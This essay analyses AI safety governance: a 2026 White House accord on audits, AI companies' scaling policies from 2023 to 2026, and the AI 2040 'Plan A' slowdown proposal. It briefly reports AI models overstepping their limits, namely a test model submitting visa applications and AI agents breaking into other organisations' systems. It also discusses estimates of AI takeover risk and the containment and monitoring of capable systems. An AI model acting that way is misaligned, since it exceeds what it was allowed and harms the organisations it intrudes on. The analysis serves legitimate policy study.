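The administration has since done more than the text required. In October its new task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force then adopted a charter, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). At the December meeting the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord itself remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

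### Judging the accord

A strong federal law was not a realistic alternative in September. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Trump had already suggested that he wouldn't sign one. By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The strongest detailed alternative was probably the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes its main provisions: government-licensed auditors, a power to suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and penalties for companies that disobeyed. But the House had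 left in mid-September and was not due back until after the election.

Some of the accord's benefits would have come anyway, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised independent evaluators. The accord adds most at companies that had not. The Biden administration had also collected several voluntary promises, and announced another in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). These promises did not prevent the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, though nobody knows what would have happened without them.

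Read charitably, the accord is meant to make companies check their own safeguards properly, and it doesn't mention slowing down because that is outside its scope. The missing penalties, undefined terms and lack of a testing method can be fixed, and the companies' meetings on standards are an obvious place to start. Secrecy about audit results is more serious, because customers and legislators can't press a company about a fault they never hear of. This flaw isn't fatal, because the company's board does hear of the fault and can act on it.

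A rough estimate with invented numbers shows when the accord would do net harm. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a quarter of possible catastrophes would begin with a fault that a good auditor could find at one of the six companies. If the accord makes such an audit 10 percentage points more likely, and companies fix half of what auditors find, the accord prevents one catastrophe in 80, which lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Suppose also that a binding audit law would lower the risk by 3 percentage points. The accord then does net harm if it cuts the chance of the law by more than about 8 percentage points (0.25 ÷ 3).

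The accord probably hasn't made a federal law much less likely, because the Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed it. Voters hadn't lost interest either. Eastland cites a poll from the time in which more than seven in ten preferred candidates who backed stricter AI rules. State law is the bigger worry. Trump's order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal money from states that regulate AI, and Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that in March 2026 his administration again called for overriding state laws. If Congress accepted the accord as a reason to override them, California could lose the compulsory audits that its expert panel recommended in November.

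As of early December 2026, the accord deserves qualified support. Experts should advise the companies and their auditors. A funder could pay for a pilot in which researchers plant faults in a company's monitoring and see whether the auditor finds them. A skilled auditor should take one of the new jobs only if it comes with real access to the models. Outsiders can say publicly that the accord is better than nothing, provided they also say it is unenforceable. Nobody should rely on it yet. When Zuckerberg wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology, nobody had carried out an audit under it.

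Several facts could turn that support into refusal.

| What to watch | Consistent with qualified support | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Most companies hire a competent one, even a few weeks late | Auditors depend on the companies for other business, or cannot test unreleased models |
| Response to bad findings | A company delays or changes the model | Companies release models with serious faults that auditors reported |
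| Secrecy | Companies publish summaries | Contracts stop auditors from warning officials about a danger that a company has left uncorrected |
| Stronger laws | Signatories support compulsory audits or stay neutral | Signatories or officials use the accord to defeat a federal bill or override state laws |

The last row matters most because, by the numbers above, losing the law would do twelve times as much harm as the accord does good. If one company behaved badly, that would be a reason to stop defending that company, but not to give up on the audits at the other five.

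An outside group could apply this now by saying that the accord may produce useful audits but does nothing to slow development. It could add that its support for the accord will end on 31 March 2027 unless at least four of the six companies have named their auditors and said what the auditors were allowed to test. It should also say that it will support compulsory audits either way.

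## Worked case: the AI companies' scaling policies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies were making voluntary safety promises long before six of them signed the White House accord. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the scaling policies, which base the safeguards a company must have on the dangerous abilities of its models. People worried about AI risk immediately argued over whether such policies would lead to stronger rules or take their place. Three years later, we can check much of what they said.

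### How a scaling policy works

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 with Karnofsky's help. In *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, the group said a policy should specify which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when continuing without better ones would be too dangerous.

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and the company's models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would judge this by whether the model completed half of a set of test tasks.

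Level 3 required stronger safeguards. Security had to be good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights and even a state would find the theft expensive. Anthropic could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get serious help with a catastrophic attack from it. If Anthropic became able to train such a model before it could meet these requirements, it would have to pause training or delay the release.

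Anthropic left the safeguards for level 4 and above largely undefined because those models were still several generations away, but it promised to define level 4 before training anything beyond level 3. It also allowed itself to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's March 2026 review for the research organisation GovAI. Their example is a reckless rival that is about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent.

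### What supporters expected

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) forecast that scaling policies would make effective regulation more likely, because governments could build on practices that companies already followed. He wrote that he would have significant reservations if he believed they would make it less likely. He also expected early policies like Anthropic's to create urgency about safeguards, and to make a pause more likely if the safeguards came too slowly.

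Christiano didn't think this would be enough. He estimated that a very good policy, carried out well, might cut the risk about tenfold, but he thought people could reasonably complain that a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible". One reader found the tenfold figure wild, and forecast that even a strong international treaty would cut the risk only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano replied that his figure assumed international coordination, and that his main worry was whether anyone would carry out the policies properly.

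This assumption greatly reduces what a supporter could expect from the policies. If the chance of everything going as Christiano described was 5% (an invented figure), and the policies otherwise did nothing, they would remove 4.5% of the risk on average (0.05 × 0.9). A 20% risk would fall by 0.9 percentage points.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, called scaling policies "pauses done right". He argued that people who want a pause presumably have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to write it into their policies. He hoped governments would then turn the companies' promises into law. By the time a model might be able to take over, its developer would have to understand it well enough to show it was safe, or stop. Hubinger thought companies would agree to this because the strictest conditions applied only to future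 models, and companies give up future profits more readily than present ones.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation. Since they didn't, he called scaling policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who see less danger. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can still agree that a company should stop if its tests reveal a serious danger, and Karnofsky hoped this agreement would make well-designed regulation easier to pass. He disclosed a financial interest, through his wife, in Anthropic and OpenAI.

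He also warned that governments might decide that the policies were sufficient, or copy them into law instead of doing something more ambitious. He thought this risk was fairly low. If there was strong political support for regulation, politicians would treat the industry's own rules as a minimum, and if there wasn't, voluntary rules would be better than none.

### What critics expected

Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, pointed out that US regulators require a nuclear reactor design to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage. Anthropic set no such limit for its models. It called some dangers unlikely without saying how unlikely, so nobody could check whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Campos also objected to the emergency exception, which he called a "white knight clause" that kills commitments, because a company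 that sees itself as more responsible than its rivals can always find a reason to stay ahead of them.

Campos expected scaling policies to do harm by default, because supporters could defend the general idea by describing a strict policy while companies published weak ones and promised to improve them later. He knew of no evidence that a framework like this had improved substantially within a few years. He suggested renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He also wanted each company to admit that it could not show its policy was sufficient, and to point readers to a separate list of rules that governments should impose.

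In October 2023, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe accused some of the policies' supporters of dishonesty. They claimed that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, but mostly praised scaling policies in public. They said this led politicians and investors to conclude that there was an acceptable way to carry on. They also said Amodei was already using Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. They said companies were using Christiano's ideas to "safety-wash" their scaling, and criticised him for his silence.

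In his post that month, Christiano wrote that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately. Karnofsky also openly stated a preference for a global pause. One reader of Leahy and Gabe's post added that supporting a second-best policy isn't lying. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. This answers the charge of lying, at least for people who have said what they would prefer, but a politician who never reads their blog posts could still get the wrong impression.

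Another critic objected to Karnofsky's use of the word "compromise", arguing that if somebody wants to kill you, you don't negotiate over how many limbs they can take. Amodei had put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, so the critic saw no reason to look for a middle ground with him. Karnofsky answered that being a compromise counts in a policy's favour but doesn't settle the matter.

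The critic was right that disagreement alone is no reason to compromise. But refusing to negotiate with an attacker is wise only if you can fight him off or escape. In 2023 the critics had no way to stop Anthropic from training models, and the company would have continued with or without a published policy. The critics had a better argument if the policy made it harder for anyone to stop the company later, as Leahy and Gabe argued.

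### Adoption and legislation

Supporters were right that other companies would follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and 11 companies besides Anthropic had done so by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that a requirement to have something like a scaling policy is a substantial part of the most promising AI laws. He has also noticed that officials care a great deal about whether companies can follow a safety practice without slowing the industry down, so it is much easier to require what companies already do. But he says no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions.

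These laws fit Christiano's forecast that the policies would help regulation. They fit Karnofsky's fear equally well, because governments have largely copied the policies into law and gone no further. To tell which came true, we would need to know whether stronger laws were possible and whether the policies hindered them.

The scaling policies seem to have helped the case for legislation in California. Anthropic could point to the companies' existing policies when it wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, and they were not among his main reasons for vetoing the bill. Their effect in Washington is harder to tell, because companies may have cited them in private meetings as a reason not to legislate, and nobody outside those meetings would know.

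### What the first policy changed at Anthropic

Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its new model was too weak to help somebody build a chemical or biological weapon. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, believes that without something like it, the company would not have become so good at resisting jailbreaks. Many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and partners that sold access to Claude had to install the same protections. Because Anthropic had announced the goal publicly, a busy team could not easily ignore it. Karnofsky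 isn't sure the result was worth the effort, though.

This is the best available evidence for Christiano's claim about urgency, since Karnofsky saw it happen and can say how it worked. But he is defending a policy he helped design, at a company in which his family has a large stake. Other companies have added similar classifiers for biological weapons, which could mean that Anthropic's policy spread the practice or that Anthropic would have added them even without the policy.

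He is less happy with the policy's effect on security. Staff put much of their effort into a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. He worries that they neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. The security failures behind the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 fit his worry only loosely, because they happened in the set-up of tests and did not involve stolen weights.

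Level 3 did not lead to any pause that Anthropic has announced. In 2023, one defender of the policy thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements alone would cause a pause. A critic replied that the requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked. The critic was right about level 3, which Anthropic says it reached at reasonable cost.

The capability levels were also much harder to recognise than supporters had hoped. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Studies like this take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

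This defeated one purpose of the policy. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important level, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But a company that doesn't know whether its own model has reached that level can't easily convince anyone else.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies in detail, and the table shows the main differences.

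| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Pause training or release, with an exception if rivals lack equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Protection of weights from theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
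| AI that could replace a junior Anthropic researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risk acceptable | No such duty until AI can double the pace of progress, and then only as a recommendation for the industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A published roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | Every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

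Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the evidence about dangerous capabilities was too ambiguous to persuade others, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research institute RAND says that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

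Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. He adds that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach the next levels within two years. Protecting the models' weights from states in that time would have meant pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Admitting that a model had reached the next level could therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

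If a company has to stop work whenever it finds a danger, outsiders have less reason to trust it when it finds none. But Anthropic could have dealt with this by letting somebody else decide whether a model had reached the next level. Version 3.0 of its policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed significant parts from the published version. Karnofsky says that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends at the obvious organisations and might donate to them, but the company has started trial reviews anyway.

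Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of scaling policies, which he always saw mainly as a way to speed up work on safeguards, try out rules that governments might adopt, and build agreement about the risks. That broadly matches what he wrote in 2023, when he hoped for agreement on conditional pauses mostly because it would help regulation. But Hubinger had recommended the policies as a kind of pause, and Anthropic had called its own policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

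The promise had been weakening for some time. According to Williams and Freund, the second version of Anthropic's policy, published in October 2024, replaced the "extreme emergency" exception with a much broader one. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of the capability levels, or was about to, without equivalent protection, which could easily happen in a close race.

Hubinger had argued that companies would accept strict conditions because the burden lay in the future. That also made the conditions likely to be dropped as the burden drew near, which it did once Anthropic expected to reach the next level within two years. Campos was therefore right that the way out mattered more than the promise. He was wrong if he meant that policies would hardly change, because the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three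 years, ending with version 3.4 in July 2026.

Campos could also claim some credit for version 3.0. By separating what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, Anthropic adopted something close to the list of adequate rules he had asked for. But Anthropic still calls dangers unlikely without setting a numerical limit on risk, which was his main demand.

### How people reacted to the change

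Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it wouldn't keep. They valued the risk reports and the roadmap, though they noted that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

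They also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain level. Neither promise would depend on what rivals did, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz was more concerned about trust. He pointed out that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. A commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to abandon commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for the lack of regulation. Williams and Freund made a similar criticism more politely, writing that if regulation is the only thing that can stop companies from undercutting one another, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

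Karnofsky responds to worries about trust by saying that people should judge each change on its merits, and that a company afraid to revise a bad policy will be stuck with it. That is a reasonable answer for someone deciding whether version 3.0 is a good policy, but it is less reassuring for someone who joined Anthropic, or defended it in public, because of the old promise. They now have to treat any new promise as a description of what the company currently intends.

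### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the break-ins of mid-2026, and OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic put off its next training run and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Christiano had expected scaling policies to make pauses more likely, but these pauses are weak evidence that they did. Nine months before its November delay, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said no particular safety risk had prompted it. OpenAI's own scaling policy may have influenced its decisions, but the break-ins would have put any company under pressure to stop and check its systems.

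The delay also bears on two things Karnofsky wrote in February. He didn't believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a scaling policy. That still holds, since no scaling policy required Anthropic to slow down. He also expected that a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He was describing the politics of the time, which the incidents later changed. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

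The rise in the share price suggests that a company can sometimes delay a model briefly without investors punishing it. One rise doesn't prove much, though, and six weeks is very short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought the old promise might require. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, so this was an early test of how investors would react to a delay. The delay came as the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Nolan describes as once its closest ally.

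Nobody can say whether the old policy would have forced a longer pause in 2026, partly because Anthropic never fully defined the safeguards for level 4. In his November essay, quoted by KTVU, Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That assurance depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas under the old policy published tests and requirements would at least have influenced the decision.

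Amodei seems to see the limits of relying on a company's judgement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. According to Scripps News, he wants governments to require testing, including of models that companies use only internally.

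### What would have happened without scaling policies

Any estimate of what scaling policies achieved from 2023 to 2026 depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. Eleven companies followed Anthropic's example, but they were also under other pressure. In autumn 2023, for instance, the British government collected safety policies from leading companies for its AI Safety Summit. Some of those companies would probably have published something similar even if Anthropic had published nothing.

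Suppose the policies raised the chance that several governments would require companies to publish safety frameworks by the end of 2026 from 60% to 90%. Suppose also that these laws cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. The policies' expected contribution would then be a cut of 0.15 percentage points (0.3 × 0.5). If the chance without the policies was really 85%, their expected contribution would be only 0.025 points.

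These gains are so small that the policies could cancel them by making a much stronger law slightly less likely. If that law would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, reducing its chance of passing by more than 3 percentage points would outweigh the gain in the first case. In the second case, half a percentage point would be enough. Neither side can measure effects that small, so nobody should be confident that the policies helped or hurt through their influence on legislation.

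The policies' effect inside companies is easier to judge. The level 3 safeguards exist, and Karnofsky can explain how the policy helped to produce them. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had scaling policies, and models from all three broke into other organisations' systems. Preventing such accidents was largely outside the policies' scope, so the break-ins don't show that the policies were useless. Anthropic's old policy had listed cyber operations only as something to assess, and version 3.0 dropped the subject, five months before the company disclosed its models' break-ins. Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic no longer thought the danger likely to be catastrophic.

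A better way to test how the companies' policies affected legislation would be to ask the people who drafted the laws in California, New York and Brussels what they copied from the policies and what they would have written without them. Their memories would be imperfect, but they would know whether lobbyists had cited the policies as a reason to leave things out.

Given what people knew in 2023, scaling policies deserved qualified support. The testing, the safeguards for level 3 and the published rules were better than nothing, and critics had no stronger measure that the companies or Congress were about to adopt. But nobody should have relied on the promise to pause, because Anthropic had written the rules, judged whether it had met them and could change them with its board's approval. A supporter could have said so at the time, and added that their support would end if Anthropic made the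 promise easier to escape. Anthropic did so in October 2024, sixteen months before it dropped the promise, and the supporter would have had to speak up then.

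## Worked case: the AI 2040 Plan A proposal

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly on the grounds that no company could meet the highest safety requirements alone. On 9 July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, published *AI 2040*, which proposes that governments slow AI down together. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* presents its proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

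### What the authors propose

Plan A is a 90-page story (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). In 2029 a US president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Owners of large data centres publicly declare their chips, each country inspects the other's sites, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. By the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Most other countries then join, forming a group called the Consortium.

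Training resumes in 2030, but governments limit how much developers can use AI to speed up AI research, so superintelligence arrives in about 2040 instead of 2030. Developers publish nearly all their research, including how they train each model, though most customers' conversations are meant to stay private. With few secrets and a limit on speed, companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. So that this progress can be undone, each superpower builds its new data centres in a third country where its rival could destroy them if the deal collapsed. Plan A calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

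In Plan A, developers stop making AI more capable in 2035, once it matches the best human experts in every field. They contain these systems with tight security and constant monitoring while using them for alignment research. By 2040 people trust the results enough to hand over a good deal of control and let AI develop further.

Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up Plan A's advice as "slow everything down". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this is not technically wrong but is easy to misunderstand. The slowdown is slow only compared with Plan A's default forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A forecasts that the economy will double roughly every year during the slowdown, and that only 8% of Americans will have paid work by the mid-2030s.

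### The authors' own odds

80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. Together these figures imply only about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the plan with its rivals in a supplement. The table gives his estimates as Hamamoto reports them, and the range of odds that five of the six authors gave for each plan happening.

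| Plan | What the US does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the time gained on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies, without sabotage | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

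The supplement gives Plan A slightly lower odds of happening than the podcast does, perhaps because the podcast figure also covers similar deals. Its authors' individual estimates of the outcome are also more pessimistic, implying a 19–30% chance of takeover under Plan A, compared with Kokotajlo's 15% for catastrophe. These may not be the same event, since a takeover might leave people alive.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and his co-authors disagree widely about the baseline. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, while Ryan Greenblatt gives 55%.

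If Plan A doesn't happen, the US might follow Plan B, C+, C or D. Weighting those four by the midpoints of the authors' odds gives a baseline of about 35%, compared with 72% for Plan A. Plan A would therefore add about 37 percentage points, rather than the 47 from comparing it with Plan D alone, at 25%. That is still an enormous gain if the estimates are anywhere near right.

### Hopes, forecasts and misreadings

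Richard Ngo criticised drafts of the plan and then published an essay about it, *Selective Optimism*. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Ngo considers Plan A an optimistic forecast and thinks readers can't easily tell which parts are meant as goals and which were included for realism. Ngo also suggested removing the dates because he thought people would focus on 2040 and neglect the details.

AI 2040 Plan A separates its recommendation, which is to carry out the plan, from its predictions of the plan's effects. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, gives a slightly different rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026): America makes only good choices, and everyone else behaves naturally.

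Neither rule settles the hardest cases. In the story, the Consortium bans the right research and pauses at the right moment. If these decisions are part of the recommendation, Plan A is advising governments to be wise, which is little help. If they are a prediction, Plan A needs to explain why two rivals that distrust each other would make them. A critic who wants to judge the strongest version of the plan first has to find out whether these decisions are recommended or predicted.

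This ambiguity made a later quarrel worse. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published nine objections to Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accused him of seriously mischaracterising the proposal.

Krier did misrepresent at least one quotation from Plan A. He wrote as if Plan A treated the lack of a central planner for AI as a fundamental problem. Plan A describes it as a constraint that any deal must work within, and proposes no such planner. Krier also exaggerated when he wrote that Plan A predicts AI companies will collect all the profits from AI. It predicts that they will be the biggest winners, but that chipmakers such as Nvidia will also do well.

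Other supposed misreadings were disagreements with the plan. Krier thought it left too little room for trial and error. The authors called this "the exact opposite" of the truth, because their plan gives people ten more years to experiment. But one reader pointed out that forcing companies to publish their research is a very large change to start with, so someone could understand the plan perfectly and still agree with Krier. Another reader thought the plan did sound like nationalisation in practice, though the companies would stay in private hands. When a member of the group was asked which complaints were about misreading and which were about policy, they replied that all the quotations were misleading "to varying degrees".

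The authors then treated Krier similarly, writing that he was in practice advocating something like Plan D, the race. Krier had supported precautions against biological risks and said that carefully designed regulation could be desirable. They may be right that his approach would end in a race, but they presented that prediction as a description of his policy.

They conceded to Krier that they had blurred description and recommendation, and wished they had done better. They also said they didn't love their own idea of a heavy tax on AI persuasion. These admissions probably helped the plan more than the list of accusations, which made one reader think better of Krier.

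### Does the best written plan deserve support?

Greenblatt thinks Plan A looks like a sound way to deal with very capable systems and is in any case "the best plan anyone's written up". He co-wrote it, so his claim needs independent checking. Some people who didn't write it broadly agree. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says the plan is by no means perfect, but he would love to see critics produce a stronger alternative. Eli Tyre considers it the most thorough plan he knows. It is also his best guess at what the world should try to do, though mainly because so few serious competing plans deal with the details.

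In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member at Lightcone, which helped with the project, said that Plan A was not the best plan they had seen, but was the best that anyone had written up in such detail. Detail makes a plan easier to criticise and repair, but doesn't make it more likely to work. A vaguer proposal may look worse only because nobody has spent a year on it.

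AI 2040 Plan A defends its format as "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare describes as testing a policy by setting out in full how it might work in practice. It argues that most AI proposals fail when somebody tries to write a believable story in which they succeed. This test is good for finding gaps, but passing it is weaker evidence that the plan would work, because the same people wrote the plan and the story.

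Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, at first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He later decided that the problem is very hard and that this is the best plan available. He was right to drop his first conclusion, because a low chance of success counts against a plan only if some alternative has a better one, and a chain of conditions can make any detailed plan look hopeless. But his first concern still matters to anyone deciding how much to rely on Plan A. Tyler John had the same reaction and still partly holds that view. He works on verification technology, but also wants more nimble plans.

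Alexander more modestly describes Plan A as a floor. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, he wants people to ask where that politician thinks AI will end up, and whether the answer is as good as Plan A. If it isn't, he thinks they should consider demanding something better.

Plan A is useful as a floor because people can use it to notice that a politician has no idea where AI is going, even if they don't believe Plan A will happen. But it can mislead them when they judge small measures. A retraining programme that Congress could pass this year would look weak beside a deal that ends most material want, and rejecting the programme for that reason would be the nirvana fallacy.

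The best plan is also not always the best one to campaign for. As an invented example, suppose a year of campaigning could make either Plan A 1 percentage point more likely or Plan C+ 3 points more likely, with Plan D becoming less likely by the same amount. On Lifland's estimates, campaigning for Plan A would cut the risk of takeover by 0.47 points, and campaigning for Plan C+ would cut it by 0.6.

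### When "propose something better" is a fair reply

"AI 2040: Plan A" asks critics to compare it with real alternatives and often answers an objection by inviting a better proposal. The invitation is fair when the objection is to a drawback that every realistic option shares. If a critic says that Plan A would leave a 15% chance of catastrophe, it is fair to ask which option would leave less.

The same reply does not answer an objection that the plan would not work, that nobody would adopt it, or that it would leave the world worse off. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse need not design another, because people can choose not to cross the river. For Plan A, the equivalent of not crossing is the baseline, and a critic who prefers it should say so and accept its risks too.

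The blogger 1a3orn raised objections of both kinds in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* The main one is that the US and China would have no agreed way to settle disputes. In Plan A's own example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

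1a3orn replies that countries sign agreements to narrow what they have to fight about. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has procedures that are meant to produce different results than raw power would. Under Plan A, each country would give its chief rival the power to damage much of its economy, with no settled procedure for resolving a dispute before one of them used that power. 1a3orn suspects that Plan A lacks such a procedure because any that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

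Kokotajlo invited 1a3orn to suggest a better form of international governance. He also argued that openness and mutual deterrence would improve on the present even if countries had to improvise a response to each dispute. That argument addresses part of the objection, since it compares the plan with the present situation. The invitation does not address 1a3orn's point that governments might refuse to sign a deal with this gap in it, in which case the plan would improve nothing.

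1a3orn also replied that a government might use its power over its rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. No instrument can show that an AI has become too dangerous in the way that radar can show missiles in the air. Experts would have to judge, and they often disagree.

The flaw looks repairable, though nobody has repaired it. One test would be to draft a procedure for the Chinese company's discovery and ask former officials from both countries whether their governments would accept it. If several serious drafts failed for the same reason, that would be good evidence for 1a3orn's suspicion.

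Kokotajlo had a stronger reply on surveillance. 1a3orn had objected that inspectors' equipment would let governments read almost anything people do with AI, and that the plan offers only weak guarantees of privacy. Kokotajlo asked whether surveillance would be any less dangerous under Plans B, C or D, where fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would see less of what they do. He also offered changes, saying that Plan A would still work well enough if far more AI use were private and people could publish model weights. It was fair to ask for a comparison, and he didn't use it as an excuse to avoid improving his own plan.

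### What a breakdown would do

Tom Davidson's objection is more serious because, if he is right, Plan A could leave the world worse off than no plan. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then building large structures out of dry wood to study it.

Plan A holds back software but lets computing power grow. Davidson reads its figures as implying that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day. Companies could also immediately start using methods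 that had been published but forbidden.

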